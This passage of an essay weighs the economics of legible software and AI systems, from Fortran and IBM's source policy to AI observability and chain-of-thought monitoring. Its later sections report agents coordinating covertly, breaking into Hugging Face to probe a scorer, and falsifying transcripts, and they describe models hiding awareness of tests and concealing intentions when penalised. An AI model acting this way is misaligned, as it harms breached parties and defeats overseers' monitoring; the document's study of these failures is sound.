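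IBM's software for NASA offers a better comparison. For Apollo and again for the Skylab space station, the company wrote two systems of similar complexity, one for flying the spacecraft and one for simulating flights in training. On Apollo, the two teams were about equally productive. On Skylab, the flight team kept its old methods, while the simulation team adopted structured programming and became three times as productive. Both teams wrote in assembly language, so the difference can't have come from a better language. It could still have come from better people, since the simulation team's leader had chosen to try the new method. Mills, who worked at IBM, was also one of structured programming's main advocates.

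Mills describes how managers could enforce structured programming. A programmer who claimed that a structured program would be too slow had to write one to prove it. In writing it, the programmer usually came to understand the problem better and found a good solution. This rule about readable code was compulsory, but a company imposed it on its own staff because it expected to save money.

### Unix and the value of moving

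Unix, the operating system Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie created at Bell Labs, was first written in assembly language. In 1973 they rewrote it in C, a language Ritchie had designed. The new version was about a third larger, but in their 1974 paper on Unix they considered the increase acceptable because it did more and was much easier to understand and modify.

Writing Unix in C helped even more when people wanted to run it on other computers. Each assembly language works on only one family of processors, so moving an operating system usually meant writing it again. With Unix, engineers could write a C compiler for the new machine, replace the small part of the system that dealt directly with the hardware, and compile the rest. By 1977 Unix was running on a computer from a different manufacturer.

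Portability adds a saving to H every time a program moves to a new kind of processor, but it is different from readability. A portable program can be hard to read, and a clear assembly program runs on only one kind of processor. C offered both, so it is hard to tell how successful it would have been with readability alone.

### COBOL and the Pentagon's condition

The claim that readable languages spread without mandates holds up well for Fortran. Nobody required companies to switch to it, although public money helped pay for the switch, since the IBM 704's main customers were aerospace companies that did much of their work for the government.

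COBOL, a language for business data, is a harder case. In April 1959 Mary Hawes of the computer maker Burroughs called a meeting of manufacturers, users and academics to plan a common business language. According to gilpress in *Developing COBOL*, a survey that year found that an average data-processing installation had spent $800,000 on programming, and that translating those programs for a new machine would cost another $600,000. The US Defense Department supported the project because it wanted to run the same programs on different computers. A committee combined three existing languages and presented a specification in December 1959. The department then announced that it would not buy or lease computers that could not run COBOL.

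This was a purchasing condition, not a mandate, but few manufacturers could afford to turn down such a large customer. They had to supply a COBOL compiler, but neither they nor their other customers had to write anything in COBOL. The department later went much further and told its contractors to write in a language called Ada.

The condition explains why one language became available on so many machines, but it explains much less about why businesses wanted a readable language. The three languages that COBOL drew on already existed, and Fortran had spread without any such pressure. Pressure may have been needed more for a common language than for a readable one. A computer maker gains when its customers can program cheaply, but it may lose when they can take their programs to a rival. The Defense Department owned machines from several makers, so it wanted to be able to move programs between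 them.

The condition couldn't make people write readable programs either. COBOL's designers wanted it to resemble English, as in `MULTIPLY HOURLY-RATE BY HOURS-WORKED GIVING GROSS-PAY`, but professional programmers soon started using abbreviations. They were the ones typing the programs, so they kept as much readability as they needed for their own work, even though managers might have liked to follow the programs too.

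### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A Fortran programmer who found a mistake corrected the source code and compiled it again. A trained network has no source code that can be corrected this way. Its developers can read the training program and much of the data, but neither contains the steps the finished model follows to answer a question. Researchers have built compilers that turn small, hand-written programs into transformer weights, the best known being Google DeepMind's Tracr, but nobody knows how to write such a program for a chatbot.

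A chain of thought looks like source code, but the model produces it while running. Correcting a bad step may therefore fix one answer, but it doesn't change the weights. Fortran's users could ignore the machine code because a compiler, apart from its bugs, preserves the meaning of a program however much it rearranges the instructions. An overseer reading a chain of thought can't ignore the network in the same way, because the model may have done part of the work without writing it down.

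Fortran also became widely used only after its speed penalty had almost disappeared. Earlier systems made programs five or ten times slower, which convinced most programmers that efficient programming could not be automated. The penalty for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers is at least ten times as large. This history suggests that they will not be used outside research until someone finds the equivalent of an optimising compiler.

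Fortran mainly benefited the people who wrote and repaired programs. A customer who bought a finished program might receive only the machine code, and the software industry later sold most of its products without source code. The precedent therefore supports the narrow hope that firms will keep designs as legible as their own engineers find useful.

### When AI writes the code

Fortran paid for itself by saving human labour. AI agents now write and repair a growing share of software, which changes both sides of the break-even rule.

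So far these agents mostly use languages designed for people, such as Python and TypeScript. They learned to program from code that people wrote, and they have to work on systems that people maintain. They also benefit from compilers that catch their mistakes. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, reported that TypeScript became its most used language in August 2025 and suggested that AI was part of the reason, because TypeScript's stricter checks make generated code more reliable.

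Readable languages also save tokens. If one statement still replaces seven machine instructions, as in early Fortran, an agent reads and writes about a seventh as much. But this saves little money. Suppose, with invented figures, that each line takes ten tokens and a million tokens cost $5. Reading a 1,000-statement program then costs 5 cents, and reading the equivalent 7,000 instructions costs 35 cents. The 20 hours that Fortran saved in the 1957 example would be worth $2,000 at $100 an hour, so an agent would have to read the program more than 6,000 times to save as much. Agents would probably also make more mistakes in machine code, and correcting them could easily cost more than the tokens.

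AI agents make hand-tuning cheap. If a program uses $10 million of computing a year, making it 5% faster saves $500,000. A firm might once have forgone that saving because it would have needed scarce specialists to write and maintain the tuned version. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one heavily used routine for AI chips up to 32.5% faster by editing low-level, compiler-generated code that engineers seldom touch.

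This fits Knuth's advice, since the routine belongs to the small part of a system where most of the machine time goes. The other 97% will probably stay in ordinary programming languages, because changing it would gain little. It is less certain that people will still be able to follow that code. An agent needs code that is short and easy for a machine to check, and a language could offer both without being pleasant for a person to read. For now, agents also work better with descriptive names and a clear structure, because they learned from programs that had them. That advantage could shrink as developers train agents on code written by other agents.

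## Products that became less readable because it paid

Fortran spread because the people who read programs themselves lost working time when programs were unreadable. But the makers of several later products earned more by replacing something people could follow with something opaque. Sometimes the opaque version worked better, and sometimes it kept customers dependent on the seller or made prices hard to compare.

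### Translation without rules

Early machine translation systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a system with 250 words and six rules. Systran, founded in 1968, later supplied far larger systems to the US Air Force and the European Commission. When such a system mistranslated a sentence, a linguist could look for the rule at fault. Fixing the rule was harder because rules interacted, so a change that corrected one sentence could spoil others.

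Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM dropped the rules in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). They treated a French sentence f as a garbled version of some English sentence e, and looked for the e that gave the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is how likely the sentence e is in English, and P(f | e) is how likely a translator would be to turn it into f. The team estimated the translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. A person could still look up these numbers, even though no linguist wrote them. The estimated probability of "hear" becoming "bravo" was 99%, because members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!"

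Google launched a statistical translator in 2006 and had stopped using Systran's software by the end of 2007. In 2016 it moved to a neural network, which has no entries that a person can look up. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) reports how people scored translations on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese into English, the statistical system averaged 3.69, the network 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the network closed about 60% of the gap between the statistical system and human translators. For English into Spanish, it closed 87%. Google was testing its own product on isolated sentences, but Systran also switched to neural networks that year.

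Translation systems haven't become readable again. Customers can supply a glossary that fixes how a system translates particular terms, which gives them some control but doesn't explain the rest of the output. This is hard to call a loss, because people who used translations had never read the rules, and the engineers who did read them preferred the better output. C, the cost of staying readable, had become very large, while B and E were small. Dropping the rules was probably right for society as well as for the firms.

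### Search ranking

Google kept its search ranking readable for much longer, for commercial reasons. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) reports two explanations from Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, for why the company still ranked pages with a hand-built formula. Its experts believed they could beat a learned model, and the search team worried that a learned model would fail badly on queries unlike those in its training data.

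More detail emerged from the US government's antitrust case against Google. The Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records Kim's account of the signals Google uses to rank pages. Engineers had hand-crafted almost all of them, apart from two learned models, RankBrain and DeepRank. They still used statistics, usually fitting a curve to data and then working out the thresholds. Kim said Google hand-crafted its signals so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Kim also said that Microsoft used machine learning so complex that its engineers had trouble finding what to repair, and considered this a big advantage for Google.

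Pandu Nayak, another Google engineer, demonstrated the debugging tool (the Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025)). For any query, it lists the results with a score for each main signal. A main signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of simpler measurements, so the difference between pages A and B on that signal is

Σ wᵢ × log(xᵢᴬ ÷ xᵢᴮ)

where xᵢ is a measurement and wᵢ is its weight. Each term in the sum belongs to one measurement, so an engineer can see exactly which ones put A above B. A neural network offers no such breakdown.

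Google's lawyers took part in both calls, and the company was resisting orders to share its data with rivals. It therefore had an incentive to describe its ranking as years of careful human work that others could easily copy. But Norvig had given a similar account 17 years earlier, when Google faced no such case.

Google began adding learned models to its search ranking with RankBrain in 2015. It adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results, because running it on more cost too much. Google's Pandu Nayak testified in 2023 that handing the whole ranking to deep learning would make it "very hard to control" (quoted in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*). By early 2025 Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models. It was also trying to recover some readability. Engineers found they could break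 the output of DeepRank, another learned model, into parts that resembled the old signals, and combining these parts with the old signals improved the results.

Google made a different choice for advertising. Search Engine Land's *How AI shapes Google's Search Ads rankings revealed in trial exhibit* (2025) reports that learned models contributed 85 to 90% of the incremental long-term revenue per thousand ad impressions. One likely reason is that a model's effect on ad revenue is easy to measure, whereas a bad search result causes complaints and lost trust, and someone then has to work out what went wrong.

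X, the social network, has gone further than Google search. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system X released in January 2026 ranks posts with a model based on Grok, its sister company's language model. xAI's *X algorithm* describes removing "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. Anyone can read the published code, including the formula that adds up a post's predicted likes, replies and shares. But a neural network makes those predictions, so readers can't tell from the code why it predicted that a particular user would like a particular post.

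### IBM closes its source code

Before 1983 IBM gave customers the source code for most, if not all, of its mainframe software, as an engineer who used it recalled in *IBM policies on distribution of "source"*. Customers used the code to fix faults and add features, some of which were so popular that IBM built equivalents into later versions of VM, an operating system that let many users share one machine as if each had their own.

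On February 8, 1983, IBM (1983) announced that it would ship selected new programs as "object code only". Customers would get the machine instructions without the source code, which IBM forbade them to reconstruct. IBM said this would better protect its "programming investment and technology" and reduce customers' need to modify the software. An attendee at a meeting of SHARE, the association of IBM's large customers, recorded the same two motives more bluntly: IBM wanted to protect its trade secrets and stop customers' programmers from changing its products (*Session S987* (1988)).

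Melinda Varian, who worked with VM at Princeton University, described the effects in *VM and the VM Community* (1997). VM/PC, the first version released without source, was slow and had missing or faulty functions. Users couldn't repair it, and it flopped. As IBM closed more of the system, customers endured long and expensive delays for fixes they could have made themselves.

The worst episode involved two rival IBM laboratories that worked on different parts of VM. One shipped a component that quietly shut itself down if it was running on the other's software. The laboratory withheld the source code for the relevant module to hide what it had done. Customers found out anyway and were furious, and within three weeks IBM had issued corrections and restored the source.

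Varian campaigned against the policy and believed it badly hurt IBM. The sales figures in the same history don't clearly support this. VM had more than 10,000 installations in late 1985 and 20,000 licences by 1989, six years after the announcement. The number had fallen to 14,000 by 1997, but cheaper computers were drawing customers away from mainframes by then, so it is hard to blame the policy for the whole decline. Many customers had spent years on programs that ran only on IBM's systems, so they could be angry about losing the source code and still renew their licences.

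During the 1990s IBM made the source code for a significant part of VM available again, which Varian took as an attempt to repair relations with customers.

The SHARE notes also describe a survey in which members most wanted source code for the main operating system and for large database and transaction programs. Users of Assembler H, a translator for low-level code, were happy with how it worked and had no interest in reading its source. This suggests that a readable design loses some of its commercial value as the product becomes more reliable, even if the remaining failures are serious.

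### Tractors that only dealers could fix

Repairing a tractor used to be mechanical work. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Deere Complaint* (2025), filed jointly with several states against the manufacturer Deere & Company, describes how the work came to depend on software. Small onboard computers now control much of the machine, and a mechanic who replaces a part may have to reprogram them. Deere made the full version of its tool for doing this, Service ADVISOR, available only to its authorised dealers.

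Farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version of Deere's repair tool that couldn't reprogram the computers or open the company's database of known faults. The FTC alleged that this gave Deere and its dealers 100% of the repairs that needed the full tool, and let them charge higher prices and sell more parts. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026) notes that the complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated the restrictions as a way to grow its parts business. Deere denied acting anticompetitively and argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because its dealers carried them out. In June 2025 a judge rejected that argument and let the case continue.

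The ruling also addressed why buyers hadn't chosen another make over Deere. Even farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a tractor might not have foreseen what they would cost over its lifetime. A buyer can easily compare the prices of two new tractors, but not the cost of waiting for a dealer during a harvest six years later.

Deere settled in July 2026. For ten years, under the order the FTC announced, it must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers, including the ability to read fault codes and reprogram parts. It must also share new tools once more than half of its US dealers have them. In April, Deere had agreed to pay farmers $99 million in a separate case (Raza 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). Owners get a readable account of what is wrong with the machine, which is what most of them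 wanted, but neither settlement opens Deere's source code.

Lawsuits opened tractor repair to independent mechanics, although in principle a rival could have competed by advertising tractors that any mechanic could fix. The FTC pointed out that carmakers already give independent toolmakers the information they need. But competition alone didn't produce that openness either, since carmakers agreed to it nationwide only after Massachusetts passed a right-to-repair law in 2012.

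A seller can also withhold information from customers without locking anything. Google's search query reports tell advertisers which searches caused their ads to appear. A 2024 court opinion, quoted in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, found that these reports had become less informative and that Google had profitably raised its ad prices well above the competitive level. Google said it had removed rare searches to protect privacy. The opinion doesn't establish that the less informative reports caused the higher prices, but advertisers who know less about what they are buying have a harder time objecting to the price.

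### Confusing prices

Google, IBM and Deere all dominated their markets, so their customers had few alternatives. But strong competition doesn't necessarily make sellers clearer. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studied sellers of computer memory on Pricewatch, a price comparison site, using about a year of prices from the site and a retailer's sales and cost records.

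Pricewatch made competition for the cheapest memory modules ferocious. The estimated price elasticity was about −25, meaning that a 1% price rise cut sales by roughly 25%. In the standard model of a firm selling one product, the most profitable margin is

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ 25 = 4%

Retailers responded by making the listed price less informative. They advertised a low-quality module at a very low price, then steered visitors to better ones on their own websites. Customers were much less sensitive to the prices of the better modules, so retailers could earn higher margins on them. Some also listed a low price and made up the difference on shipping, until Pricewatch limited shipping charges. Pricewatch made that rule because it needed shoppers to trust its lists, and it restored some clarity without any law. The evidence comes from one retailer and one kind of product, but the records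 of costs and sales make it unusually direct.

Célérier and Vallée found a similar pattern in a much larger market. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017) covers 55,000 retail structured products that banks sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. The return on these investments depends on a formula, often linked to share prices. They used text analysis of the formulas to measure each product's complexity, risk and headline rate, which is the return it pays if everything goes well.

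Suppose, with invented figures, that a product advertises 8% a year. It pays this only if three named shares all end the year above their starting prices, which has a 40% chance of happening. There is a 50% chance that investors just get their money back, and a 10% chance that they lose 45% of it. The expected return is

0.4 × 8% + 0.5 × 0% − 0.1 × 45% = −1.3%

A savings account at 2% would be better on average and much easier to understand, but the advertisement would be less attractive.

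Interest rates fell over the period, but the headline rates on these products did not, and the products became more complex and more often risky. Products with higher headline rates tended to be more complex, and the more complex products appeared to earn the banks more. This is a correlation, so complexity may not have caused all of the extra profit. Still, it is hard to explain why banks would add conditions to a product's best-selling feature if buyers fully understood those conditions. Readability returned mainly through regulation. Since 2018, EU law has required sellers to give retail investors a standard document of at most three pages on each product's risks and costs.

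An honest competitor can fail to win customers by exposing the trick, as Gabaix and Laibson explained in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Suppose a company sells printers below cost and makes its profit on expensive ink. A rival with fair prices for both could warn customers about the ink. But a customer who understands the warning does best by buying the underpriced printer and finding cheap ink elsewhere. The rival has then paid to educate someone who buys from the other company, so it is better off keeping quiet.

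### How representative are these cases?

These examples are hand-picked, and how they came to light biases the selection. Many of the documents about Google and Deere became public through lawsuits, and companies don't get sued for keeping their products readable. The cases show that firms can profit from opacity, but not how often they do.

A fair sample would start from a list made without knowing the outcomes, such as the 200 best-selling software products of 1985. Researchers would record who could read each product at the start, then check again ten and twenty years later. They would include products that failed and exclude changes required by law. They would need separate counts for engineers, customers and outsiders, because Google's ranking, for example, would count as readable only for engineers. Célérier and Vallée came close to this for one market by studying so many of its products,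 but most of the other cases here are single companies.

Such a sample would include some large successes for openness. Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read, has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017. IBM closed its own source code in 1983, but it promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001 and bought Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, for $34 billion in 2019.

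Competition alone didn't keep Linux open, since its licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to supply the source code. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, is a better test. Its licence lets companies sell closed versions, and several have, yet the open version still thrives. The engineers who choose a database often have to repair systems built on it, and the companies that pay for PostgreSQL's development mostly make their money from something else.

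Companies can also protect their revenue without hiding their source code. MongoDB in 2018 and Elastic in 2021 changed the licences on their database and search software because cloud companies were reselling it. The new terms restricted competitors but left the code public.

### When to expect opacity

A large performance advantage for the less readable design is the most reliable predictor that a product will switch to it. Neural translation was so much better than translation by readable rules that no customer had a reason to pay for the rules. Where the gap was smaller, as in Google's search ranking for many years, easier debugging saved enough money to keep the readable design in use.

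A product is also more likely to stay readable when the people who want to read it are the ones who pay for it or build it. Google kept its ranking readable for its own engineers, who had to fix it, but not for the website owners whose income depended on it. Paying isn't always enough, though. Deere's customers wanted to read their tractors' fault codes, but being unable to read them didn't cause them problems until years after the sale.

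Sellers are likely to make products opaque when they earn money from what customers don't know or can't do for themselves. Price competition does little to prevent this, and on Pricewatch it made the problem worse. The remedies came from regulators, courts or a marketplace with its own reputation to protect.

AI developers, like Google's search team, save on debugging when they can read their systems. But if less readable systems performed better by as much as they did in translation, that gain could outweigh the saving.

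## What firms spend on seeing inside their own AI systems

Google's search engineers could repair their ranking because they could see which measurement had put one page above another. Firms that run AI agents now buy observability tools, which are marketed as offering similar visibility. They record what a running system did, including its inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs. Faster repairs save engineers' time and keep customers, so they are the most direct part of B, and firms pay for them without a mandate. But most of these tools record what happens around the model, so they work just as well with an opaque design.

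### One failed task

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. A customer who bought two lamps has sent one back and wants a refund, but the agent refunds both. The trace, which is the record of that one task, might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Step | What the trace records | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and plan | Customer wants a refund for one lamp; agent plans to find the order, check the return and pay | 2,000 | 150 |
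| First tool call | Order lookup finds two lamps at $40 each, total $80 | 2,200 | 50 |
| Second tool call | Returns lookup times out | 2,400 | 50 |
| Third tool call | Refund of $80 goes through | 2,500 | 250 |
| Reply | Agent tells the customer it has refunded the lamp | 2,900 | 100 |

An engineer can see at once from the trace that the returns lookup failed and the agent carried on without it. The obvious fix is outside the model, in the refund tool, which should reject any payment that doesn't match a recorded return. The trace also shows that the task cost 4.5 cents, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so the $40 mistake cost almost 900 times as much as running the agent.

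The trace doesn't show why the agent chose $80. The model may have mistaken the order total for the price of one lamp, or guessed that both lamps had come back. It may have learned in training that finishing a task earns more reward than stopping to ask. The full chain of thought might show the reason, but some developers give customers only a summary.

Engineers can often find the cause of an agent's mistake by replaying the task, without reading the model's reasoning. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refunds $80 in 30 of 100 replays, but in only 2 of 100 after the shop renames the "total" field "total for all items". The old label probably caused most of the errors.

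If the shop has 200 failures like this a year, and traces cut the average repair from six hours to two, it saves 800 hours. At $100 an hour, that is worth $80,000 a year before the cost of the tool.

### What the market sells

The products differ in what they read, and only one common kind depends on readable reasoning.

| Product | What it reads | Needs readable reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Prompts, tool calls, results, time and cost | No |
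| Evaluation | Outputs, scored by tests, people or another model | No |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning text and actions | Yes |
| Interpretability | Weights and activations | No |

General monitoring companies such as Datadog sell tracing for AI alongside their older products, and specialists such as LangChain and Arize combine it with evaluation. Many of these companies support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model used, the tokens read and the tool called, so a firm can change monitoring supplier without rewriting its software. By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers, which may contain private data, so a record can follow the standard without containing any reasoning.

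Larger companies have been buying companies that specialize in tools for monitoring AI systems. In 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, bought Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software its own researchers used to follow models during training. The database company ClickHouse bought the tracing company Langfuse in January 2026.

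Surveys suggest tracing is already common among firms that build agents. In late 2025, LangChain surveyed 1,340 people and found that 89% had some form of observability for their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. LangChain sells these tools and probably reached many of its own users, so the figures are weak evidence about companies in general. Forecasts of the market's size are even weaker evidence. Many come from companies that sell the tools or the forecasts, and the totals depend on how much ordinary software monitoring they include.

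Investors have also backed companies that try to interpret the inner workings of the network itself. Goodfire, the best known, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. LangChain had reached the same valuation four months earlier. These valuations reflect what investors hope to earn and don't measure how much customers spend.

Goodfire's product has a narrower market than tracing tools because it reads activations, which requires access to the model's weights. A company that uses a closed model from OpenAI can trace its agent but can't have Goodfire inspect the network. The technique is also young. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that Goodfire's claim that most neurons are understandable rests on "preliminary audits", and that Goodfire had not begun full audits of its largest example, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights.

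Builders' priorities were similar before the current market existed. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) reports on a survey of 52 people who built AI systems and interviews with seven more, conducted for Mozilla. The builders wanted transparency mainly to debug their models and make them more accurate. They paid less attention to explaining decisions to the people affected, and legal compliance was among their least common motives. One said that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. All the survey participants worked on transparency, so other builders probably cared less.

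Nineteen of the same builders answered a question about after-the-fact explanations. Twelve distrusted them outright, and the other seven were sceptical or unsure. A few interviewees preferred simple models that needed no explanation tools. That was realistic for forecasting or credit scoring in 2023, but it isn't for a firm that needs an agent to write software.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

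In July 2026 OpenAI had to find out why its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to break into software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work there. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought. They used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse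 this material.

This material helped them identify the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They had figured out within hours how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag by cheating. OpenAI had never implemented this check. An investigator who saw only the break-in might have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Some agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway.

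The fix depends on the agents' motive, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company reviewed chains of thought from training and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. These findings pointed OpenAI to specific changes in what it rewarded and in what an agent could do when a task looked impossible.

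The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Ordinary tracing is vulnerable to the same trick because it relies on the list of tool calls being accurate.

People could not read most of the text themselves either. Redwood Research says the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that some of the assistants lied, but thought the work would have been impossible in the time available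 without them.

The incident is good evidence that readable reasoning helps a developer diagnose a failure, but it doesn't show that reading activations would have worked less well. Henry notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

### From records to alarms

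Diagnosing a failure afterwards is much easier than catching it in time. Before July, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mostly when its staff used agents for coding, and paid less attention to research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. This is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but the company had also used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting that behaviour, so a test on the next unfamiliar incident would be more convincing.

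OpenAI already had some warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on June 27. Unusual requests to OpenAI's systems, not the agents' reasoning, triggered the alert that finally led the company to the agents on July 19. More readable text would have helped only if the right people had seen it and acted.

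Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is very different from raising useful alarms across millions. The arithmetic supports this concern. Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless transcripts, staff receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are real.

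A second check that dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps the real ones would leave staff with about 19 cases to examine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a series of checks like this: probes that read activations, then an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates further, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, 2026).

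OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. No law required the company to monitor chains of thought, but it had strong reasons of its own to do so. After the incident, it stopped all training and use of the main model and delayed the training of its most advanced systems, and losing weeks is a serious setback for a company racing to release better models.

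Firms have less private incentive to prove that their monitors work. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) argue that independent evaluators should work inside developers and test claims such as that monitoring covers every internal use. Developers often build the monitors from their own models, which may share the faults of the agents they are watching.

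Developers also can't correct a model's bad intentions as directly as a Fortran programmer could correct a bad line. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for the bad intentions it writes down can teach it to hide them. Developers have to change the task, the reward or the safeguards instead, which is usually slower.

### Reading the activations instead

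Anthropic is investing more in tools that don't depend on what a model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The autoencoders helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters commercially as well as for safety, because a developer wants to know whether a model will behave the same way for customers as it did in testing.

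*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, on a standard coding test, the tool's descriptions suggested the model had recognised it was being evaluated in 26% of the problems. It adds that the descriptions depend on which layer of the network the tool reads, so auditors need to confirm them by other means.

An earlier experiment changed a model's activations as well as describing them. Henry recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals that they associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases. That rate was no worse than its predecessor's, but a developer relying on the original test would have expected no misbehavior.

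Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later, focusing on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

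### Do the tools support legible designs or replace them?

A tool supports a legible design if owning the tool makes the design worth more to the firm, and replaces it if owning the tool makes the design worth less. Writing V for the value of what a firm has, a tool supports the design when

V(design and tool) − V(tool) > V(design) − V(neither)

For the shop with the lamps, tracing partly replaces legible design. Its engineers take six hours to repair a failure with neither, and two hours with traces. Suppose readable reasoning alone would cut the time to three hours, and having both would cut it to one and a half. Without traces, readable reasoning would save the shop three hours per failure, or $60,000 a year. With traces, it would save only another half hour, or $10,000 a year, so a shop like this won't pay much extra for a legible model.

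Tracing can also make an opaque model easier to sell. A cautious buyer may be satisfied with a complete record of what an agent did, limits on what its tools can do, and a way to replay mistakes. These protections are real and may be enough for a task like handling a refund. They are less helpful when the harm depends on the agent's intentions, or when the agent can falsify the record.

Chain-of-thought monitors, by contrast, give developers a reason to keep their models' reasoning readable. Nobody could review millions of transcripts without them, and if the reasoning were unreadable, the monitors could check only the agents' actions. The incentive is stronger for a developer that has built the monitors, trained its staff to respond and avoided a costly incident. This is probably the strongest private incentive for legibility at the leading laboratories, and because it comes from their own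 use of agents, it doesn't depend on customers seeing or paying for anything.

Tools that read activations could weaken that incentive if they became reliable, since a developer could then avoid some of the monitorability tax and still find most of the faults in its systems. For now, readable reasoning also helps researchers use these tools, because they can compare it with the activation readings and look into any disagreement. But Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for Anthropic's investment, so some of the spending on interpretability is a response to designs becoming less legible.

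## Whether customers can recognise legibility and will pay for it

Readable reasoning is useful to a developer that monitors its own agents, even if customers don't notice it. It would be worth more to the developer if customers paid extra for it, but they would first have to be able to tell a legible system from one that only gives convincing explanations.

### What a buyer can check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can check them. A shopper can see the colour of a coat before paying, and learns how warm it is by wearing it. But nobody can tell from eating an apple whether the farmer used pesticides. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence qualities, because a buyer cannot check them even after using the product.

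Legibility is only partly a credence attribute, meaning one that buyers can't easily verify even after using the product. Before buying, a company can see whether a system shows its reasoning in plain English, and within a few months its engineers know whether the text helps them fix faults. It is much harder to find out whether the text accurately describes how the system reached its answer, which is what matters to a bank defending a refusal or a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. In a Lawfare interview, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson said that people want explanations that make sense to them, and that these needn't be causally correct.

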